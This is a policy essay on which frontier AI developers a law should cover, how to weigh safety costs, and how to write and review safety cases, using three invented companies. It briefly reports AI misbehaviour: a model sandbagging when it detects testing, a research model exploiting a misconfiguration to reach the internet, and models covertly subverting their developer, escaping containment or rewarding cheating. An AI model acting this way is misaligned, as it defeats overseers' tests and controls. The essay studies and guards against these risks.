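The remaining option is demonstrated capability, meaning what a model can do in tests, such as helping a novice to grow a pathogen. It comes closest to measuring what legislators are worried about, and Anthropic thinks the law may need to use it as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But if the law covers developers once they find a dangerous capability, they have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection and add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

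### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies based on their own characteristics, such as research spending, and then to address the risks of everything those companies do. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to do so this year.

They argue that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer questions, or reflect what dozens of small models can do when a developer runs them together.

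Even counting the operations is difficult, because developers restart failed training runs from an earlier point and use one model to generate training data for another. Each state would have to decide whether those operations count, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. A threshold based on spending avoids this problem, since the developer pays for the failed run and the generated data either way.

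Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. A developer might have a very capable agent without knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the danger would come from using them together. Rules written for each model separately would miss both cases.

A law that requires a document for each new model invites disputes over what is new, because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to new software. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether or not it calls the result a new model. A legislature could use the same test to decide when a company must write a new safety case.

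They also acknowledge that a company could split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators already handle such arrangements by asking who controls whom, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with five to ten American firms at the frontier. That reply is convincing, and California already counts affiliates' revenue. They accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous models from companies that spend far less spread widely, and they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the risks it would leave out.

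Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has some of the vagueness they dislike. It counts spending on models meant to show adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company's accountants could disagree about which projects qualify. As an intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a law that uses compute to decide who is covered and then regulates the whole company. California's law already does this in part, since the frameworks it requires must cover security, internal use and governance.

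### Three invented companies

Suppose that Alder, a large laboratory, trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $12 billion a year on AI research.

Birch has 60 employees, earns $40 million and spends $150 million. It trained its model with a new method, using only 3 × 10^25 operations. In tests, the model helps novices with dangerous biology as much as Alder's does.

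Cedar is the software arm of a medical-supplies group with $3 billion of revenue, hardly any of it from AI. It downloaded a model that another developer had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then trained it further on laboratory procedures, which took 10^24 operations and cost $20 million. The extra training made the model more useful to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

| Trigger, taken alone | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
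|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute over 10^26 | Yes | No | Only if the original training counts |
| Training compute over 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Only if the original training counts |
| Group revenue over $500 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's combination | Yes | No | No |
| Demonstrated capability | Yes | Yes, after testing | Yes, after testing |

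Using money to decide who is covered can leave out a company like Birch, whose model is as dangerous as Alder's. Birch's small size does nothing to protect the people at risk. The California Legislature found that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. Waiting to pass that law was a reasonable risk if such companies are rare and somebody notices the first one in time.

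A threshold based on demonstrated capability covers Birch, but Birch has to test its model before anyone can know that the law requires it to test. The law could avoid this problem by setting a low compute threshold, for example 10^25 operations, that triggers only a short set of tests chosen by the regulator. A company whose model did badly on them would have to meet further requirements.

It is debatable whether SB 53 covers Cedar. The statute counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which would put Cedar's model over 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and Cedar used a two-hundredth of what the original developer did. Counting only Cedar's own computing fits better with the legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If a court also counted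 the original training run, Cedar would owe the full set of duties because of its parent company's large revenue from bandages.

Whatever the statute means, someone should consider how Cedar's training changed the model. A developer that offers a model for download can foresee many of the changes people will make, and its safety case should cover them. Cedar is better placed to explain a change the original developer could not have foreseen.

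Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will have been trained with over 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of the 200 will be unremarkable by then. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, taking into account whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

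### The small-company objection in Illinois

Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, made the case for small firms to Illinois legislators considering SB 315 in May 2026. He called the yearly audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local. He also argued that firms adapting other people's models typically fall within the definition of a frontier developer, and that as the industry grows, "$500 million in revenue is actually not that much money".

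OpenAI testified in support of the bill, arguing that a standard aimed at the most capable models lets smaller companies thrive. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". But WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive model now takes billions of dollars of capital.

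The supporters are more convincing about audits, because only developers with more than $500 million of revenue have to pay for one, and a company that size can hire a lawyer. Kudon's point about adapted models is stronger, as Cedar's case shows. If the wording is unclear, even an exempt firm must pay someone to find out whether it is covered. His point about growth is also fair, though a legislature can raise the revenue threshold, and Anthropic would adjust it for inflation.

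If a full safety case costs $5 million a year to prepare, that is 12.5% of Birch's revenue and 0.025% of Alder's. Exempting Birch would save it the money but leave the public exposed to any risks from its model. A regulator could instead supply standard tests or pay for some of them, which would reduce Birch's cost without treating its model as safer than it is.

### How much a company must spend on safety

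A developer covered by the law needs to know when it has done enough. In Britain, the standard for industrial hazards is that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and offshore operators have to meet it in their safety cases. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the test that the Court of Appeal set out in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

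Neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for "gross". HSE's nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that a company should pay up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers, twice the value for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. Safety engineers call this multiplier the disproportion factor.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, and better monitoring would halve that chance. If the law values each life saved at £2 million and applies a factor of ten, the calculation is:

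- Expected deaths without the measure: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a year
- Expected deaths with the measure: 0.5 a year
- Value of the lives saved: 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million a year
- Most the developer must spend: £1 million × 10 = £10 million a year

The developer would have to adopt the monitoring if it cost £8 million a year and could probably refuse it at £30 million. The £2 million is an invented round number. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses £1,336,800, at 2003 prices, in a worked example about a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, so with a factor of ten the owner might have to spend about £93,000.

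Under the checklist, HSE counts only losses that the company never recovers. A developer would probably object that three months of extra testing would be ruinous, but sales that arrive three months late would add little more than interest to the counted cost. Sales lost to a rival for good could count in full. Losses to other people do not count, so the calculation leaves out a patient who waits longer for a drug that the model might have helped to discover. Some people will consider this a serious omission.

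HSE also does not consider the company's size or financial position, according to slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019). Birch would have to spend the same £10 million as Alder, even if it could not survive the expense. The American state laws, by contrast, ask less of companies with less money. The British approach is sounder for catastrophic risk, because the number of people who could die does not depend on the developer's revenue. HSE does adjust the amount of paperwork. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, says the extent of the demonstration should be proportionate to the level of risk.

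### When nobody knows the probability

The £10 million depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, and an error there passes straight through to the answer.

| Yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | Expected lives saved per year by halving it | Most the developer must spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | £1 billion |

Two competent people could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance that a new model will help someone kill 10,000 people. A developer that wanted to avoid a £5 million measure would only have to adopt the lower estimate, and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong.

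HSE has a partial remedy for uncertain figures. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, and the company has not used the worst value, a cost of less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. By the same reasoning, if the factor were 100, a developer that estimated its risk at 1 in 10,000 could not cite cost as a reason to refuse any measure under £1 billion a year. A legislature might want to be that strict, but the calculation would then justify refusing almost no measures, so the developer would have little reason to do it.

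The method also fails for events from which society could not recover. Halving a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people would justify spending £8 trillion a year, which no company could pay. HSE would put such a risk in its "intolerable" category, where a company must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost" and cannot rely on ALARP. An AI law therefore needs a ceiling on the worst risks, with ALARP applying only below it.

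Developers can still use the arithmetic to compare measures without knowing the probability. If two measures each halve the same risk, and one costs £5 million and the other £50 million, the developer should start with the cheaper one, because the probability affects the benefit of both equally.

HSE never accepts a cost-benefit calculation alone, and a company cannot use one to undermine established good practice. AI developers have much less established practice to start from than chemical plants do, so a regulator that wanted to use ALARP would first have to publish a list of minimum controls and keep it up to date.

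### Principles and detailed rules

A list of minimum controls is a set of rules, while "reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable" is a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two ends of a scale and recommends a different point on it for each duty. A rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol, while a principle might say only that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". The trade-off resembles the one between prescriptive and goal-setting rules for oil platforms. A company may also stop thinking once it has finished a list of rules, and a principle leaves the developer unsure what will satisfy the regulator.

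Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and building the regulator's skills as fast as possible. The law could become more detailed as people learn which safety practices work.

Their advice rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. In their view, regulators lack expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires.

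That last assumption is true of Alder, which can employ a department to talk to the regulator, but it is doubtful for Birch, which may much prefer a list of tests it can finish. The assumptions about incentives and expertise are also in tension. A company with a strong reason to cut corners will benefit from a vague duty if the regulator knows less than it does, so principles without close oversight could be weaker than mediocre rules.

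Some duties can already be written as rules. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and checking whether they met that deadline doesn't require a theory of AI risk. Deciding whether test results justify releasing a model takes judgement, so a principle suits that duty better.

### A sample clause on scope and depth

The following clause is an invented illustration and comes from no law or bill.

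> 1. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must complete the regulator's screening tests and report the results before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.
> 2. The developer must also prepare safety cases if (a) it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI development in any of the last three calendar years, or (b) the regulator finds from test results that one of its models could materially contribute to a catastrophe.
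> 3. A developer under paragraph 2 must prepare a safety case before any decision likely to substantially increase a model's capabilities or catastrophic risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.
> 4. A company that modifies and supplies a model made by a developer under paragraph 2 must prepare a safety case for the modification, unless the original developer's safety case covers it.
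> 5. The safety case must show that the risk is below the limit in Schedule 1, and that the company has taken every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The company's size and finances do not affect that judgement.
> 6. The safety case must contain more detail where the risk is greater or less certain.

The low compute threshold in paragraph 1 covers companies with harmless models, and more of them each year, but still misses dangerous models trained with less compute. Screening tests keep the cost down, but the regulator has to write them, and developers will learn to prepare for them.

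The regulator must read private accounts to apply the spending test. A finding under paragraph 2(b) would cover Birch, but only after testing, and Birch could challenge the finding in court. Birch would also have a reason to run the tests badly, so the regulator would need the power to repeat them.

People will argue over what "substantially" means in paragraph 3. A list of specific changes would be clearer, but developers would design their updates to avoid the changes listed. Paragraph 4 makes Cedar pay for work that may show its modification is harmless, and it does nothing about an individual who alters a downloaded model at home.

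Paragraph 5 could put Birch out of business. A legislature that could not accept that might keep the standard unchanged and pay for the safety measure with public money. Under paragraph 6, companies with the most unfamiliar designs would have to write the most, which will discourage some of them from trying a new design even when it would have been safer.

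## Writing a safety case for a frontier model

Once the law covers a company like Alder, somebody there has to write the safety case. Britain's nuclear engineers have been learning to write safety cases since 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The literature on safety cases for frontier AI began with two papers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use into families. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described the parts of the document: its scope, the objectives the model must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Readers of a safety case should presume that the model is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise.

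Suppose Alder wants to offer a new model to the public and must show that the model does not significantly help novices make a biological weapon. All figures for Alder and the would-be attackers are invented.

### The model, its users and the baseline

A safety case covers one model in one setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that specifies the size of the model, how the developer trained it, who can use it (anyone with a free online account) and how the company watches for misuse (an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff). Alder should add the software the model can operate and any exceptions to the company's usual rules. If Alder switches off its biology filters for a few hundred approved researchers, a case about the general public does not cover them.

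Alder also has to define "novice", perhaps as someone with no laboratory training beyond school. A microbiology graduate might gain more from the same model, or less, so the company needs a separate claim about graduates.

The word "help" implies a comparison. Alder should compare its model with textbooks and ordinary web searches. It will be tempted to use the best rival already on sale, because the difference will usually be small. But if each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, ten releases multiply that chance by about 2.6 (1.1^10), and no single safety case reports a significant change.

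### A claim with a threshold

Nobody can test a claim of "no significant help" until Alder says how much help is significant. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is at least one in ten million. The figure is only an illustration, but it has the right form because it describes an outcome. A safety framework describes a process, so a developer that relies on its framework's thresholds must also explain why a model below them is safe enough.

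Alder decides to claim that its model adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a novice killing at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon. That is a thousand times looser than the sketch. To turn it into something a laboratory can test, Alder assumes that 20 novices a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI:

- Without the model: 20 × 1/100,000 = 2 in 10,000 a year
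- If the model raises each novice's chance by half: 20 × 1.5/100,000 = 3 in 10,000 a year
- Added by the model: 1 in 10,000 a year

The claim therefore holds if the model makes novices less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

That factor depends heavily on a guess about the number of attackers. If 200 people a year try, the permitted factor falls to 1.05. The regulator should supply the number, because intelligence agencies know more about such people than Alder does. This would also stop each developer from choosing a convenient number. At the stricter threshold of one in ten million, the permitted factor with 20 attackers would be 1.0005. No trial could measure so small a difference, so Alder would need a different kind of argument.

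### Breaking the claim into parts

Safety engineers start by listing hazards, then work out what must be true for each to stay within its limit. They often draw the result as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the claims it depends on below. Alder's claim about novices depends on three others:

1. With its filters off, the model makes novices less than 1.5 times as likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks.
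2. The tasks are a fair substitute for the real thing, so a model that significantly helped someone make a weapon would also raise success at the tasks.
3. Over the next year, users will not get much more out of the model than the people in Alder's trial did.

If all three are true, the main claim should follow. Without the second, Alder would have shown only that novices do badly at its tasks.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, provides a real example involving another kind of risk. In November 2026 it agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It divided the question into four claims, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims depend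 on each other, because finding no attempts at subversion means little unless an attempt would have left detectable signs.

### Choosing the arguments

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, or if a user tried with its help. A control argument is that oversight and other safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were inclined to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause harm but will reliably behave as its developers intend. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers it has good reason to believe.

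In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers could use inability arguments for then-current systems, but would need the others once models had much more dangerous capabilities. Inability arguments are attractive because a company can test what a model can do more easily than how it will behave in every situation. But they go out of date, since developers are trying to make their models more able. Trustworthiness matters most for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. It offers less protection when a human attacker intends the harm and can disguise a dangerous request as harmless.

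Alder's three sub-claims form an inability argument. Alder could add a second argument, that its filters would stop a novice even if the model could help.

Later authors have produced templates for particular risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published one for the claim that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a case based on control. Feakins and colleagues find a basic mistake in the cyber template. It lists evidence beneath a claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Alder would make the same mistake if it only wrote "novices did no better with the model" under its main claim. It has to explain why failure at the laboratory tasks makes success with a weapon unlikely, for example because both require the same manual skills.

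Templates would save smaller companies like Birch a lot of work and make cases easier to compare. Clymer and colleagues suggested going further by turning some arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is meant to fit the particular system, and that fixed standards would bring back the prescriptive rules that safety cases replaced. They are right about systems that differ greatly. A standard way to run a trial of novices would do less harm, provided developers could depart from it and explain why.

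### Evidence from a laboratory trial

Buhl and colleagues would attach to the safety case a report on how the developer identified the risks, expert advice on which capabilities would be too dangerous, the full methods and results of the tests, a report from outside specialists who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much users might improve it after release. Alder should include unfavourable results too, since a reader cannot judge one test without knowing how many others the company ran.

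The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Some participants had help from AI models available in mid-2025. Of these, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI help. If the groups were almost equal in size, that is four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

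The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Even allowing for chance, it's unlikely that the models would enable more than about one novice in eight to finish.

It is much weaker evidence for Alder's first sub-claim, which concerns the ratio of the two groups' success rates. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models may have hindered people, made no difference, or almost tripled their chance of success. Alder needs to rule out an increase by a factor of 1.5. If about 6.6% of people succeed without help, a trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling that out, even if the model made no difference.

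Alder could get more information from fewer people by testing easier steps. If half of the unaided group can complete a step, about 100 people per group would be enough. But the second sub-claim then becomes harder to defend, because Alder would have to argue that a model that doesn't help with the easier steps won't help with the hard ones.

Even a larger trial in 2025 would not have settled the question for later models. A newer model may diagnose a failed experiment that an older one could not, or guide a novice through the whole sequence instead of answering separate questions. Developers also release models faster than anyone can run laboratory trials. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

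A developer could apply one trial's results to a newer model by testing the old and new models on the same written problems about laboratory work. If the new model did no better, the trial would give some support to its safety case. If it did much better, the developer would need a new trial or a different argument. The problems would have to be hard enough to show a difference, because two models that both score 98% could still differ in how much they help someone in the laboratory.

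### Looking for reasons the case might fail

For each sub-claim, Alder lists the defeaters, says what it has done about them, and estimates how likely the sub-claim is to be true. The table gives one defeater for each sub-claim, though a real case would have many more.

| Sub-claim | Main support | Defeater | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes novices less than 1.5 times as likely to complete the tasks | Alder's own trial, with filters off | The model recognised that it was in a test and gave worse answers | 0.90 |
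| The tasks are a fair substitute for making a weapon | Independent biologists compared the skills involved | The model helps most with planning, which the tasks leave out | 0.85 |
| Users will not get much more out of the model within a year | Specialists spent three months improving prompts and tools | Users combine the model with another company's biology software | 0.90 |

To answer a defeater usefully, Alder needs to state what it would expect to see if the defeater were true. A model that was holding back, for example, might do better when the same questions looked like ordinary customer requests, so Alder could compare the two sets of answers. To test the combination with biology software, Alder could let some of the trial's participants use the software. Where Alder has no good answer, it should say so and lower its confidence. If every defeater on the list had an answer, that would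 suggest the search for defeaters was not thorough.

### Combining the confidence figures

A reader who sees 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 might suppose that Alder is almost 90% sure of its main claim. But the claim needs all three sub-claims to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

If the sub-claims are not independent, overall confidence lies between 0.65 and 0.85. It is 0.65 if no two sub-claims can be false together, because the doubts then add up: 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.65. It rises to 0.85, the confidence in the second sub-claim, if the doubts overlap completely, so that the first and third are false only when the second is also false.

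Alder's doubts probably partly overlap. For example, if its specialists are bad at getting the best out of the model, the first and third sub-claims could both be wrong. The total is therefore likely to be somewhat above 0.69, though nobody can say by how much. All these figures assume that the main claim follows from the three sub-claims, and any doubt about that lowers the total.

The second argument, about filters, would help. Suppose Alder is 60% confident that its filters would be enough by themselves. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − (0.31 × 0.40), or about 0.88. The improvement is smaller if the same skilled users can both get more out of the model and get past the filters.

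A developer can also think its model is probably below a risk limit when the average risk is well above it. If Alder's claim is false, the model might make novices ten times as likely to succeed, which would add 18 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Alder's confidence in the claim is 0.69, so this possibility adds 0.31 × 18, or about 5.6 in 10,000, to the average risk, which is therefore more than five times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

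A legislature should therefore say whether its limit applies to the developer's best estimate or to an average that includes the chance that the safety case is wrong. A limit on the average protects the public better but is much harder to meet. Alder would have to be more than 94% confident in its claim, so even the version with filters would fail.

### Changes that reopen the case

In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training, set at 10% of the original training compute. When later improvements use up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Alder can do the same, and should also name the decisions that would invalidate its arguments, such as weakening the filters or giving the model new laboratory software.

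Alder can revise its case before it takes a decision like that, but someone may steal the model or find an easy way past the filters without warning, while thousands of people are using the model. The case should specify what Alder will do until it has an answer, such as blocking all detailed biology questions.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026. Three weeks later, METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI would have needed to promptly revise any safety case that relied on that system to contain a model.

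### When the case should be due

The law can require a safety case before training, before employees use the model, or before release. An early deadline leaves more time to change the model, but the company knows less about it.

Before training there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to base its case on earlier and smaller models and on the security of its computers. OpenAI did some of this work in August 2026. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, while it studied smaller runs for evidence that the model would behave and the safeguards would work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that raising security standards caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Some precautions, such as leaving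 dangerous biology out of the training data, can be taken only at this stage. Training itself can also be hazardous. Singh reports that in September an OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet.

A safety case written before internal use can draw on tests of the actual model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it suspended access. This episode is a reason to require a case before internal use, but it also shows that a developer can't gather all the evidence before anyone uses the model. The law could allow a small internal trial based on a short case, and require a fuller one before the rest of the staff get access.

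The evidence is strongest just before release, but so is the company's incentive to read it favourably, because it has already spent the money and may have promised customers a date. This deadline is early enough for Alder's claim about novices, who cannot use the model until Alder releases it. It is too late for a claim that the model will not sabotage the company's research or escape from its computers, because the model could do either before release.

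Much of the literature on AI safety cases focuses on deployment. Feakins and colleagues consider this a serious departure from established practice. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that flight tests are only part of the evidence. They think an AI developer should maintain a safety case from the start of development until it retires the model. They also criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate safety case on pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. A single document with several deadlines would meet both objections, because the developer would add to the same argument as it learned more.

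OpenAI's policies set different deadlines for different risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

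### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further. It said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unexpected behaviour.

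The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of OpenAI's initial guidelines for training a model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and attack their own containment to find gaps. They should also keep records that nobody can alter and use a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

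Other guidelines cover how the company makes the decision. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report on both, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. These details come from a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

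The dissent report would improve almost any safety case, since people seldom search hard for faults in their own plans. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as the Indian Express notes, and leave out internal and external deployment. They are also largely good practices, and a developer that followed all of them would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The blogger thezvi praised the list but did not think it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

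By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. These reviews are similar to legal deadlines, except that the company sets the standard and can change it.

In December OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Developers would then not have to write a case for every minor run. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between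 laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company also left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. Until a better measure exists, the start of a large training run is a more reliable deadline, because officials can tell when it has happened.

### A sample clause on contents and timing

This wording is the author's own illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

> A safety case must identify the model, its users, the software it can operate, and its safeguards. For each catastrophic risk in Schedule 2, it must state a claim that evidence could disprove, with a numerical threshold or an explanation of why the developer cannot give one. It must set out the sub-claims on which each claim depends, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence, including unfavourable results. It must list the known defeaters and the developer's answer to each. It must also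 state the developer's confidence in every sub-claim and in the claim as a whole, and show how the developer combined them. The developer must complete the parts on training and containment before it starts or resumes a large training run, the parts on internal use before employees use the model beyond a limited trial, and the remaining parts before release. The safety case must say which changes or discoveries would invalidate it. The developer must revise the case before making such a change. After such a discovery, the developer must restrict the model at once and revise the case within 30 days.

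Paragraph 2 lets a developer explain why it has no number for a risk instead of giving one, and some developers will overuse this option. A strict requirement would force them to give numbers even for risks that nobody understands well enough to estimate. Paragraph 3 requires a company to hand over results that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it, so its own lawyers may discourage it from running tests that could go badly.

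The figures that paragraph 4 requires will look more exact than they are. Developers will also learn which totals get approved and may adjust their estimates to reach them. Leaving the figures out would hide the problem, since readers would have to guess what a developer meant by "high confidence".

Paragraph 5 could delay research before anybody has shown that a model is dangerous, and the regulator would have to define a "large" run and a "limited" trial. A single deadline at release would be cheaper to follow, but it would not cover dangers that arise inside the company before then. The duty in paragraph 6 to restrict a model at once could cut off hospitals and other customers over a report that turns out to be wrong. A developer could reduce this disruption by designing restrictions that affect only the dangerous uses, but it would have to build and test them in advance.

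## Checking a safety case and finding its faults

Alder has finished its safety case, and someone must now decide whether to believe it. The reviewer could be a colleague from another team, an outside evaluator or an official, and the law will determine what each may demand. All of them are at a disadvantage, because developers know more about their products than regulators do. Kelly, an engineer at the University of York who developed much of the modern method for writing safety cases, calls this a knowledge imbalance (Kelly, 2011). He wants developers to state and justify their assumptions so that a reader can question them.

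### Five checks

A reviewer saves time by starting with the main claim, since good evidence cannot rescue a claim about the wrong danger.

Before she opens Alder's document, she should write her own list of ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, because reading Alder's list first will make it harder to think of anything missing from it. Her list might include misuse by trained biologists or by thieves who copy the model, while Alder's claim covers only novices who use the model through its servers. Alder may deal with the other dangers elsewhere, but she can't treat a case about novices as covering them. She should also confirm that the model Alder describes is the one it is selling, with the same filters and exceptions.

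To check whether the argument follows, she assumes that all the evidence is flawless and asks whether the claim must then be true. Even if the novices in Alder's trial failed every laboratory task, the model might still help one of them find and pay a skilled accomplice, so Alder's argument has a gap to fill. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating arguments that a risk is under control from reasons to trust the people and tools that produced the evidence. When authors mix the two, a long account of the testers' qualifications can hide how short the discussion of the danger is.

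Then she asks whether the evidence bears on the claim. Suppose that Alder's specialists tried 300 times to get past its filters and failed every time. When n independent attempts all fail, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n:

- 300 failed attempts: below 3/300, or 1%
- 30,000 failed attempts: below 3/30,000, or 0.01%

If users make 100,000 dangerous requests in a year, a 1% success rate would let 1,000 of them through. The rate could be higher if real attackers are more skilled or patient than Alder's specialists.

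Looking for missing defeaters is harder, because the reviewer has to think of something the case's writers did not. Hawkins wants developers to pause after each step of the argument and look for challenges before building the next. In his simplified example, the manufacturer of an insulin pump argues that the pump is safe for routine use because the company has dealt with the hazards in its log, namely low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A reviewer should ask how the manufacturer compiled the log, since the argument does not cover hazards that nobody recorded.

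Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's faults. If her 10 faults are also a third of the total, there are about 30. Together they have found 18, which leaves about 12. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, and software engineers have used the method for faults in code. The estimate tends to be too low, because both reviewers will find the obvious faults.

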